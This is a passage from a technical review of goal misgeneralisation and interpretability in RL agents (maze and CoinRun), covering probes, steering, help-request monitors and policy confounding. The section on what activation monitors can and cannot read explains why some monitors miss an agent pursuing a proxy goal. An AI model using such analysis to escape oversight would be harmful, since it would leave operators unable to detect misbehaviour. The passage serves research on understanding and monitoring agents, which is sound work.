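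To see how the network represented its target, the experimenters replayed one trajectory through a T-shaped maze with each of four items at the end. The same channels responded to all four items, rather than a separate channel to each, with activations that rose and fell together but at different levels. The average correlation between items was 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth.

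This made the agent easy to redirect. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go to the green key first 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The experimenters traced the first result to negative activations, which mark areas the agent has yet to visit. These move towards zero as the agent collects each item, so raising all the activations imitates a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The experimenters could not fully explain why lowering the activations favoured the red key.

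Another experiment tested whether the negative activations mark items or places. In a maze with one item in each of four arms, the experimenters set the activations covering three of the arms to zero, and the agent always went to the fourth. When they shuffled the items, it still avoided the same three arms. In this network, the signal therefore seems to mark a place worth visiting, whichever item is there. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, which makes the result more convincing than one obtained by steering with extreme values.

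The experimenters also fitted linear probes for the current target and the direction of the next move:

| Layer | Accuracy for the current target | Accuracy for direction |
|---|---|---|
| Second convolutional | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Third convolutional | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Fourth convolutional | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| First fully connected | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Second fully connected | 76.8% | 67.3% |

As in the maze network, the target is easiest to read in the middle layers and harder to read near the output. But even in the second fully connected layer, where the network is choosing a move, a probe that combines all the activations identifies the target about three quarters of the time. This supports the possibility that Betley's layer contains more information about the destination than channels 121 and 73 alone.

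In normal play, the next target follows from which keys are still visible, so a probe could reach 99.3% accuracy on the target by recognising the stage of the game, without detecting anything about the agent's choice. The steering experiments offer a way to distinguish these explanations. When an added constant sends the agent to the green key while the blue one is still on the screen, a probe on the layers after the edit should predict "green" if it detects the target the agent is pursuing, while a classifier given only the image should still predict "blue".

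## What CoinRun agents represent about the coin

The maze network records the location of the cheese in its middle layers even when the mouse goes elsewhere. It is less clear whether CoinRun agents keep a similar record of the coin, because three sets of experiments seem to conflict. One network has a feature that responds to coins. In another, the critic's estimate is about the same whether or not a coin is visible. Experiments on a third suggested that its activations do not represent the coin at all.

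### A coin feature in a middle layer

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four co-workers studied a CoinRun agent trained for about 2 billion steps. Its network had only five convolutional layers, and the agent failed about one level in 200. The coin was the only source of reward, so the critic effectively estimated the probability of getting the coin, discounted slightly for delay.

To find out which activations raised or lowered that estimate, Hilton's team used a method called integrated gradients. It increases a layer's activations in proportion, from zero to their actual values *a*, and adds up how sensitive the critic's output *F* is to each of them along the way:

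$$A = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The contributions in *A* add up to *F*(*a*) − *F*(0), the difference between the estimate and its value when the layer is all zeros. The team then looked for a few combinations of channels that captured most of the contributions, and found that these were mostly single channels. Those in the third convolutional layer included detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies. Coins generally raised the estimate, and hazards lowered it.

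The coin detector sometimes made errors. In one episode, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay beside a wall, and the critic's estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one step. Hilton's team concluded that the network had misclassified the shape as a coin. The error was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, but it suggests that a coin-like appearance could influence the critic.

The team tested the hazard detectors more directly by removing the buzzsaw signal from the input to the next layer. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, with no measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. The edit left some detection intact, since the unedited agent lost 32.20% of levels to buzzsaws when the team made them invisible. A similar edit made the agent collide more often with enemies moving left. The team reported no such edit for coins, so there is causal evidence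 that the hazard features guide the agent's actions but none that the coin feature does.

In ordinary levels, the coin and a long wall appear together at the end, so a critic can divide the credit between them in many ways. Hilton's team described an estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The table shows their two example divisions and a third in which the coin gets no credit.

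| Credit for coin | Credit for wall | Both visible | Wall only | Coin only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | −1 | +3 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 |

All three critics are equally accurate in training, so a coin feature that contributes positively on ordinary levels does not show how the critic will respond to a coin without a wall or a wall without a coin.

### A critic that values the wall

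Researchers can tell these critics apart by showing them images in which the coin and the end of the level do not always appear together. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first described agents that run past moved coins, and the 2022 version of the study also tests the critic. It compares the critic's average estimate for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This critic resembles the one in the last row of the table.

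An average over 950 images could still miss a small effect. If the images are divided equally among five stages, with and without a coin, each group has 95 images. If the estimates within a group have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the coin's effect is about ±2.8 percentage points. A rise of 3 points, like the one in Hilton's network, would be barely detectable. Comparing the same image with and without the coin would remove most of this variation.

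Langosco and colleagues also calculated how sensitive the critic's output was to each pixel. It was at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin, but the coin stood out in some images too. They acknowledge that the coin might therefore have some influence on the critic's output, though the wall seems to have more.

The critic seems to have learned to value reaching the end wall, while the actor seems to have learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. An agent that acted on those estimates would have stayed there or turned back, but this one kept moving right in all 114 cases. Even allowing for chance, the true rate at which it does so is probably above 97%.

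This mismatch is possible because the critic evaluates the actor's choices only during training. In ordinary levels, the episode ends when the agent gets the coin beside the wall, so training never penalises the actor for a tendency to keep going. The agent could therefore pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one, so finding a coin signal in the critic would not show that the actor uses it.

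### Hilton's network with moved coins

A network can also detect coins and still run past them. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) took the network that Hilton's team had published, which has a coin feature, and tested it on levels where the coin had been moved. It went to the right-hand end and missed the coin unless it happened to run into it.

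jbkjr and Langosco also repeated the attribution analysis on the new levels. The coin generally no longer contributed positively to the critic's estimate, and they no longer found a feature that responded to coins regardless of their surroundings. Several features had coins among their strongest examples, but often together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. They considered these results somewhat inconclusive. The network was sensitive to the coin in some way, and its response seemed to depend on the context.

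Hilton replied with several reasons for caution. One is that the network was trained on the original version of CoinRun, which shows the agent's speed in two small squares at the top left of the screen. The moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares, so the images differed from the training images in more ways than the researchers had intended. Their absence could have affected the coin feature directly, because that feature also responded to one of the squares when the agent was moving right at full speed.

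Another problem is that the researchers used the moved-coin levels both to select the important features and to measure their contributions. If the coin feature's contribution had shrunk, the analysis might have left it out even though it still had some effect. Hilton suggested selecting features on ordinary levels and then measuring their contributions on levels with moved coins.

The coin's contribution could be smaller because the early layers detect the coin less strongly away from the wall, or because the later layers give the same signal less weight. Hilton expected both. For example, if the coin signal fell from 4 to 2 and the critic's sensitivity to it fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the contribution would fall from about 2 to 0.5. Measuring the coin channel's activations separately from their effect on the critic would show how much each change mattered.

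The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. A feature that responds mainly to platforms and only slightly to coins could still have coins in most of those images, so the method may partly explain why several features seemed to be about coins. Hilton agreed that the agent's behaviour is best described as trying to get to the end of the level, so the comments are only about what the network represents.

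### Asking an expert for help

Activations might be useful if they could show that an agent needs help before it runs past the coin. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* with two PPO agents, one trained on ordinary CoinRun and an expert trained on levels with moved coins. The ordinary agent played 1,000 moved-coin levels and could request an action from the expert at any step.

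The simplest triggers measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. Trinh and colleagues tried five:

- the probability of the most likely action;
- the highest score before the network converts scores into probabilities;
- the probability of the action the agent had sampled;
- the score of that sampled action;
- the entropy of the action probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly.

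They set the thresholds from the agent's behaviour in training. With the first trigger at the 20th percentile, for instance, the agent asked for help whenever its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training steps. On the new levels, it asked for help in about 20% of steps.

All five triggers improved on the unaided agent, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it encountered the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent might have recognised at the wall that the coin was missing. Or standing at the wall may itself have been unfamiliar, because training episodes usually ended there. Placing a visible but unreachable coin by the wall could help tell these explanations apart.

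They then tried Deep-SVDD, a method for detecting unusual observations. It trains a separate neural network φ to map ordinary observations as close as possible to a central point *c*. The anomaly score of a new observation *x* is based on its distance from that point, for example

$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2$$

One version received the image and another the activations from the agent's penultimate layer. The activation version did better than the uncertainty triggers, while the image version did only slightly better than them. Its requests were spread throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the activation version's requests and a coin appearing in the middle of the level.

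Asking for help at random did significantly better than the uncertainty triggers and about as well as Deep-SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests bring help early in the level. If an agent spends ten steps near a coin and asks with probability 0.2 at each step, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one expert action there. A trigger that responds only at the wall provides no help near the coin. The improvement over the unaided agent therefore does not show that the triggers detected the relevant problem.

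### Two helpers with different inputs

To find out how much better the requests could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two helpers on the moved-coin levels themselves. At each step, a helper chose between the ordinary agent's action and the expert's. One helper saw the image, and the other saw only the ordinary agent's latent features, which are its internal representation of the image.

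| Helper's input | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's latent features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both helpers did far better than all the earlier methods, and even better than the expert acting alone. The helper with images consistently asked for help when a coin appeared in the middle of a level. The helper with latent features tended to ask near ledges, where the ordinary agent might jump over the coin. Many of the coins in its training levels were on ledges, so it could do well this way without detecting coins.

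Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin. This is a plausible explanation for why the uncertainty triggers and the activation version of Deep-SVDD missed the coin, but their experiments do not establish it.

A helper may not learn to use all the information available to it. The ledge strategy already did better than the expert alone, so learning to detect coins may have added little reward. PPO had produced the same kind of shortcut in the original agent, which learned to go right when going to the coin would have worked equally well. Training a classifier specifically to detect coins would push it more strongly to use any coin signal in the latent features.

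The Deep-SVDD result is also only weak evidence that the coin is missing from the activations, because the image version had little success even though its input contained the coin. Part of the difficulty may be that ordinary levels contain many images with a coin and many without one, so only a coin away from the end of the level is unusual. Training a detector to map all ordinary images to nearly the same point does not specifically require it to preserve information about where the coin is in the level.

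The request rates are also hard to interpret. A helper that did not represent coins could still make more requests when no coin was visible, if those images happened to contain more ledges. For example, a helper that made requests in 30% of images near ledges and 2% of other images would produce the rates of 6.1% and 13.4% if ledges appeared in about 15% of images with a coin and 41% of those without one. But Trinh and colleagues attribute the strategy to coins often being on ledges, which would seem to favour more requests when a coin is present. Either the helper's strategy was more complicated, or something else differed between the two groups of images. Matching the images by ledge and position would help to determine which.

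An agent that runs past moved coins may still represent the coin in its activations. The network that Hilton's team published ran past them, yet it was still sensitive to the coin in some way.

### How the findings fit together

The experiments examined different networks at different stages of their computation:

| | Hilton's team | Langosco and colleagues | Trinh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
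| Game version | Original CoinRun | Procgen | Procgen |
| Part of the network | Third of five convolutional layers | Critic's output | Actor's output and latent features |
| Measurement | Contributions to the critic's estimate | Average estimate with and without a coin | When the agent or a helper asked for help |

The simplest explanation for all three is that at least some networks have a coin signal in their middle layers, but it has little influence on their outputs. The critic can rely on the wall, and the actor can keep moving right. By the penultimate layer, the coin signal may be weak or mixed with other information. In the maze network, too, the target's location was easier to find in the middle layers than in the direction channels near the output.

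The coin signal may also depend on the coin's surroundings. In ordinary training, a network could use one feature for "coin beside a wall" without needing a general coin detector. This would explain why the 2020 feature became hard to find when the coin moved. It also fits the yellow-brown shape that resembled a coin, which was beside a wall too. It would not explain why the critic in the 2022 study showed no significant response to the coin even at the end of a level. That critic may have divided the credit differently, or its response may have been too small to detect.

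Training and network size could have contributed to these differences. Hilton's agent trained for about ten times as many steps as the agents in the 2022 study and used a much smaller network. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* relates its results to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. If the wall became a good predictor of reward early in training, there would have been less pressure to learn about the coin. These are only possible explanations, because no experiment has compared these CoinRun networks while changing one factor at a time.

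A larger study supports part of the conclusion by Trinh and colleagues. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested requests for help in 19 environments, including 11 Procgen games and 5 robot tasks. They trained helpers on the test conditions with every combination of the image, the agent's hidden features and its action probabilities. In 15 environments, helpers with access to the image did better than those with only the agent's internal information. Random requests again did surprisingly well, and no method was best in more than three environments.

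Danesh and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents trained to act alone do not acquire useful, easily extracted information about their uncertainty. They do not claim that the information is absent. Their CoinRun test also changed the difficulty of the levels, so it is better evidence about agents that lack the necessary skill than about agents that pursue a proxy goal.

### What a probe at each layer would add

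A direct test would be to train a probe to detect the coin from each layer's activations. Nobody appears to have published this test for a CoinRun agent that runs past moved coins. The closest example is from Maze. In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained linear probes to detect cheese at one particular position, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without cheese. They modified the usual network design to multiply the outputs of pairs of convolutions.

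The probes were measured by F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases that the probe finds. Scores were between 99.88% and 100% at the outputs of the main convolutional blocks. They fell to 68.36% in the fully connected layer, and were 81.20% for the action scores and 2.73% for the critic's estimate. The signal seems clear in the convolutional layers and mostly lost near the output, which would reconcile the CoinRun results.

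If half the mazes contained cheese, a probe that always answered "cheese" would have an F1 score of 66.7%, so the 68.36% at the fully connected layer may be hardly better than guessing. But the network computes its action scores from that layer, so they cannot contain information about the cheese that the layer lacks. The higher F1 of 81.20% on the action scores therefore suggests that the probe missed some of the information in the fully connected layer, and a low F1 at one layer does not prove that the information is gone.

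*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) uses a measure that makes the comparison with guessing explicit:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m}$$

Here *m* is the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. If a coin is visible in 20% of images, always answering "no coin" is 80% accurate, so a probe with 90% accuracy has a recovery of only 0.5. The study also checks whether a probe can learn arbitrary labels, which would suggest that its accuracy depends too much on what the probe itself can learn rather than on what the agent represents. It collects some data from random play because an agent's own behaviour can limit the situations in the probe's data.

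An experimenter could render each CoinRun scene with both the coin and the end wall, with only the coin, with only the wall, and with neither, keeping everything else in the image the same. They could then train a probe on coins beside the wall and test it on coins in the middle of the level. If the probe succeeded, the network would have a coin signal that did not depend on the wall. If it failed but a new probe trained on coins in the middle succeeded, the network would represent coins differently in the two places.

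The comparison should include an untrained network with random weights, because a coin changes the image and even random filters will usually preserve some trace of it in the early layers. The more informative result would be how the trained network's score changes from layer to layer compared with that baseline. The trained network's score may not be high. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) found that linear probes on PPO agents performed poorly compared with other ways of representing the screen, although it described this test as preliminary.

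A linear probe could also miss a coin signal that is encoded nonlinearly. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) compared linear probes with small neural-network probes on models that predict the next screen of a game. Both kinds of probe recovered the ball's position in Pong almost perfectly. In some other cases, a linear probe did worse than always guessing the average, apparently because the layer encoded the position nonlinearly. Testing both kinds of probe in CoinRun would make a negative result more convincing.

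If a probe found the coin in the agent's activations, the experimenter could shift the activations along the probe's direction and measure the effects on the actor and critic separately. If this made the agent turn towards a false coin in the middle of a level, the agent would have some ability to pursue coins, but the natural signal would be too weak to activate it.

### What a monitor can and cannot read

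The location of the coin signal matters for anyone who wants to monitor an agent through its activations. Let *C* indicate whether there is a coin in the middle of the level, *X* the image, *Z* the activations at some layer and *M* the monitor's output. If the agent has no memory and the monitor receives only *Z*, then

$$I(C;M) \le I(C;Z) \le I(C;X)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each stage can lose information about the coin but cannot restore it. In the extreme case, two images that differ only by a coin produce the same activations in the penultimate layer, and every monitor on that layer must then give the same output for both. More training data or a more powerful classifier would not help.

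An operator could avoid this limit by giving the monitor an earlier layer or the image itself, but the monitor's training must also lead it to learn the relevant distinction. The image version of Deep-SVDD had the coin in its input and still did poorly. The helper with images learned to respond to coins because its training rewarded it for using the expert well in levels with moved coins.

The critic would be a particularly misleading source for a monitor in CoinRun. Its estimate is high at the end of the level even when no coin is there, so an operator who treated it as a prediction of success would be most confident just as the agent reached the end without having collected the coin. The actor's uncertainty at the wall would give a warning, but usually only after the agent had missed the coin.

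Even a perfect coin detector would not show which goal the agent is pursuing, just as the maze network's cheese channels do not show where the mouse is going. To recognise a misleading failure, a monitor would also have to track the agent's movements or find activations that predict its destination. An agent that always runs right may have no internal switch between goals. The monitor would then have to compare the agent's path with the coin's location, and the monitor's designer would have to specify that the coin is the intended goal.

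## How training shapes representations and their robustness

In CoinRun, the level generator puts the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, so an agent that always runs to the end doesn't need to represent the coin separately. An agent can also create such correlations through its own behaviour. Once it settles on a route, it keeps meeting the same few situations, and features that vary independently in the environment become correlated along that route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this effect policy confounding and shows that it can lead a network to ignore information it needs elsewhere.

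### A signal that becomes redundant

The main example is a small gridworld, the Frozen T-Maze. At the start of each episode the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it then crosses the maze to a green or purple goal at the far end. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, −1 for reaching the other goal, and −0.1 for each step. The agent sees its own location at every step but the signal only at the start. It can use its past observations, so it can remember the signal.

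The best policy moves up and follows the upper path after a green signal, and moves down and follows the lower path after a purple one. From the second step onwards, the agent's position shows which signal it saw, so the agent can forget the signal and still reach the correct goal every time.

To make this exact, let *s* be the full state, which here is the whole history of locations, actions and signals. A state representation Φ keeps only some of these variables. It is Markov if the variables it keeps predict the reward, and their own next values, as well as the full state does:

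$$R(s,a) = R(\Phi(s),a), \qquad \sum_{s'' \in \{s'\}^{\Phi}} T(s'' \mid s,a) = \Pr(\Phi(s') \mid \Phi(s),a)$$

*T* is the probability of the next state, and the sum covers all next states that look the same under Φ. A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any of its variables would violate one of these conditions. In the Frozen T-Maze, the minimal representation contains the signal and the current location.

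A π-Markov representation has to meet the conditions only in the states that the policy π visits and for the actions that π takes. Under the best policy, the location alone is enough from the second step onwards. Suau and colleagues call a representation confounded by the policy if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a) \neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same inequality holds for the predicted next state. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the variables by hand and considers every state that shares those values, including states that the policy never visits. An agent that follows the best policy to the green goal always gets a reward of 1 there. If an experimenter puts it at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward is either 1 or −1, with an average of 0 if the two signals are equally common.

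Suau and colleagues prove that if a π-Markov representation has fewer variables than a minimal representation, the policy has confounded it. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict correctly in every state, which contradicts the assumption that the larger one is minimal.

A habit can also make an irrelevant variable useful. If an agent always starts in the same place and takes the same route, the number of steps it has taken determines its location, so it could choose every action by counting steps. Habits can affect which variables an agent uses even without memory. In another gridworld, Diversion, the agent sees its current row and column at every step, but the best route stays in the top row, so it can learn to ignore the row. It then fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. The usual Maze and CoinRun agents, which have no memory, could develop such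 habits too.

### Leaving the usual route

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three gridworlds, with ten runs each, and tested them in versions that forced them off their usual routes. In the Frozen T-Maze, a patch of ice pushed the agent from the upper path to the lower one, or vice versa. They compared PPO with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates the return from each possible action and learns from a replay buffer of stored past experience.

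With PPO, the return in the test version rose early in training and then fell as the agent committed to one route, although its return in the original version stayed high. DQN did well in both versions long after its policy had settled, most likely because its replay buffer still held experience from many earlier policies. When the buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences instead of 100,000, DQN's test return in the Frozen T-Maze also fell. Continuing to take a random action 10% of the time prevented this drop. For PPO, replacing 20% of actions with random ones prevented the drop in test return in the Frozen T-Maze but not in Key2Door, a gridworld with a key and a locked door.

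To see whether PPO agents had really stopped using the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same history twice, once with the true signal and once with the other colour. They then measured how much the action probabilities changed:

$$D = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s, \text{green}) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{green})}{\pi(a \mid s, \text{purple})}$$

*D* is 0 if the signal makes no difference. If the agent goes up with probability 0.9 after green and 0.1 after purple, and goes down the rest of the time, *D* is about 1.76. After 10,000 training steps, the signal had a strong influence at the top right of the maze, near the goals. That influence had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000, while the signal's influence at the start of the maze kept growing.

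In this maze the signal determines which goal is intended, so the test comes close to measuring goal separation. But it compares inputs with outputs without examining the layers between them. A hidden layer could still carry the signal after the actor has stopped using it, as seems to happen with the coin in at least some CoinRun networks.

Policy confounding also differs from the moved-coin problem because the agent's own behaviour creates the coincidence, rather than the level generator. The ice only pushes the agent into states that it could have reached in the original maze. Suau and colleagues call success in such states out-of-trajectory generalisation. They illustrate the problem with an office robot that fetches coffee by a direct corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with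 copies. More exploration during training might correct this mistake, but it could not lead a CoinRun agent to a coin in the middle of a level, because the generator never puts one there.

### How the advantage can counter a habit

PPO's weakness in these gridworlds may come partly from a detail of its usual implementation. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studied this in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. The corridor has seven squares, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at the left and a door at the right. Reaching the door brings a reward of 1 with the key and nothing without it, and each step carries a penalty of 0.01. In training the agent starts at square 2, and once it has learned the task it always has the key when it reaches square 6. In the test it starts at square 6 without the key, so it should go left to get the key first. An agent that has learned "at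 square 6, go right" walks to the door and gets no reward.

Let *Q* be the expected return after a given action in a given state. A training algorithm can scale each update by *Q* or by the advantage, which is *Q* minus the critic's estimate. If the network distinguishes only locations, the critic's estimate for square 6 is an average over having and not having the key. Suau proves that the advantage is then

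$$A_{\Phi}(s,a) = \bigl(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\bigr)$$

Here *P* is how often this exact combination of state and action occurs among all those that look the same to the network, and *Q̃* is the average return of the other combinations. Common combinations therefore get small advantages and rare ones get large advantages. Suau's figures for going right at square 6 illustrate the effect:

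| Probability of choosing the best action | Share of visits with the key | *Q* with key | *Q* without key | Advantage with key | Advantage without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 1 | 0 | +0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 1 | 0 | +0.006 | −0.994 |

If *Q* scales the updates, each step right with the key makes that move more likely, while a step right without the key has no effect because its *Q* is 0. Going left has a positive *Q* with or without the key, but once the policy is good, most steps from square 6 are to the right with the key. The network can then learn to go right there whether or not it has the key. If the advantage scales the updates, going right with the key has almost no further effect once the policy is good. A single mistaken step right without the key then has more than 150 times as much weight as a step right with it, in the opposite direction.

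With unlimited data, the two methods would give the same average update. They differ in practice because a training batch may contain few or no visits without the key. Larger batches therefore helped agents trained on *Q* in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

PPO normally uses the advantage, yet it failed in the 2023 experiments. Suau attributes this to most implementations normalising the advantages in each batch, usually by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For example, in a batch of visits to square 6 where the agent always has the key and goes right 90% of the time, the advantages are 0.006 for going right and −0.044 for going left, with a mean of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.015. Normalisation turns the 0.006 into about 0.33, so the common action again has a large effect. Of the PPO agents in the experiments,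 only those without normalisation did well off their usual routes.

The influence of the key and the signal on the action probabilities changed accordingly. After 100,000 steps in the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on *Q* mostly ignored the signal beyond the starting square, while the agent trained on the advantage used it throughout. However, the agent trained on the advantage also kept taking varied routes. It may have kept using the signal because rare mistakes carried more weight, because its data stayed more varied, or for both reasons. Training both kinds of agent on the same recorded trajectories would help separate these explanations.

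Suau draws no conclusions about more complex environments, since the three gridworlds were built to expose the problem. The mechanism also requires at least a few examples in which the usual correlation between the confounded variables does not hold, as when displacing 2% of the coins improved CoinRun agents. If the coin is always at the end of the level, there is no such example for the advantage to emphasise.

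A similar problem affects world models. In Push-T, an expert that is far from the block nearly always moves towards it. A model trained on expert demonstrations can therefore predict the next screen well by assuming that the agent will approach the block, whatever action the planner proposes. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Avoid-T, where the agent has to keep away from the block. The individual positions and movements had all appeared in training, but many of their combinations were rare. The models failed on Avoid-T and on other tasks of the same kind. Models that received the true positions of the objects instead of images also did worse, so poor visual representations were not the only cause of the failures.

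### More levels and clearer features

If narrow experience encourages shortcuts, more varied training should produce features that correspond to real objects. Jacob Hilton's team proposed a similar idea in 2020, the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops features people can understand if and only if its training data vary enough in the relevant respect. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the team found understandable features mainly in the layer that detects objects.

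To test the hypothesis, the team chose seven training-set sizes, from 100 to 100,000 CoinRun levels, and trained two networks at each size. Two researchers separately rated eight features in each network. A feature counted as interpretable if it responded consistently to the same kind of object and its effect on the critic made sense. Each figure in the table is an average over the two networks, and the feature ratings are also averaged over both researchers.

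| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Interpretable features | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% | 70–96% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance did not reveal the difference. The two networks trained on 100 levels completed 62% and 64% of unseen levels. In a separate network trained on 100 levels, the critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects. Memorising the remaining steps is the same kind of shortcut as counting steps in a gridworld.

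Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, completion of unseen levels improved by 11 percentage points but the features became no easier to interpret, so the two measures do not always rise together. The interpretability ratings are also subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers did not know how many levels each network had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from the smoothness of the critic's estimates. They also stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could have exaggerated it. Hilton's team considered the hypothesis highly unproven.

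The experiment gives causal evidence that training on more levels improves performance on unseen levels. It does not give causal evidence that interpretable features improve performance, because the additional levels may have improved both separately.

Interpretable features did not ensure that the agent pursued the coin either. When other researchers tested the network with the clear coin feature, it ran past coins that had been moved. This is compatible with the diversity hypothesis, because the positions of platforms and enemies varied in training but the coin was always at the end of the level.

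### Information in the actor and the critic

Instead of asking people to judge features, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much information activations contain about particular quantities. They compared the usual shared network with a design in which the actor and critic each have their own. They trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game and measured mutual information, which for quantities *X* and *Y* is

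$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mutual information is 0 if the two quantities are independent. If an agent spends equal time in each of 200 levels, activations that identify the level exactly contain ln 200 (about 5.3) units of information about it. Garcin and colleagues estimated the values from the distances between neighbouring activations in a sample of 4,096 time steps. The table shows how four measures changed in PPO agents when the actor and critic had separate representations.

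| Information about | Actor, compared with sharing | Critic, compared with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one moment to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Which activations follow which | −96% | +324% |

An imaginary assembly line shows why the actor and critic might need different information. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. The actor can choose the best action knowing only whether the current part is defective, but the critic also needs to know how many parts are left, which depends on the level, to predict future reward. The most compressed representation that still lets the actor make the best choices distinguishes only "accept" from "reject".

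The same reasoning suggests why an actor might not represent the difference between a goal and a proxy. If the coin and the end of the level always require the same action, a fully compressed actor would have one state for both, though real networks may not compress this much.

Information about the level matters because an agent can use it to memorise solutions. Garcin and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that the generalisation gap is at most

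$$\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(Z_A;L)}$$

where |*L*| is the number of training levels, *Z*<sub>A</sub> is the actor's representation and *D* is twice the largest possible return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, there are 200 levels, and the representation contains 2.5 units of information about the level. The gap can then be at most 0.32. Removing 20% of that information lowers the limit to 0.28.

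This is only an upper limit, so an agent with a lot of level information may still generalise well. For example, phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO that also trains the actor's representation to predict future reward, increased the actor's information about the level, yet the agents performed better. The improvement depended on large, varied batches for the extra training, which probably helped the actor learn patterns that hold across levels.

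The theorem also covers only unseen levels from the same generator, so it sets no limit on failures with moved coins.

The 37% increase in the actor's information about future reward is surprising, because a separate actor isn't trained to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the critic might train the actor indirectly through the advantages, or might change the agent's behaviour so that its observations contain more information about reward. To distinguish these explanations, they divided the information in the representation by the information in the observations. For example, if the information in the observations rises from 1.0 to 1.4 units and the information in the representation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the representation has gained 40% but the ratio is still 0.5. In PPO the ratio did not change significantly, which supports the second explanation. A difference between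 two agents' activations may therefore reflect where the agents went rather than how their networks process observations.

Using separate representations improved scores on both training and unseen levels, even compared with a shared network that had four times as many parameters. Because the experimenters changed the architecture directly, its effect on the scores is causal. But separation changed several kinds of information as well as the agent's data, so the experiment does not show that having less level information caused the improvement. The results did not support another candidate explanation, which is how completely a representation captures the environment's dynamics. The last two measures in the table together indicate this, and their sum had no significant correlation with performance.

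Weights can also help predict how well an agent generalises. In *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), a neural network predicted agents' generalisation scores from statistics of their weights. In CoinRun, the predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.568, accounting for about 32% of the variation. However, the statistics had been chosen for their correlation with the scores, and the predictions don't show which goal the agents had learned.

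### Which situations DQN and PPO treat as alike

The choice of learning algorithm affects which situations a network represents similarly. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained DQN and PPO on a labyrinth where the agent makes six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. The two networks had the same layers up to their outputs, and both learned to solve the task.

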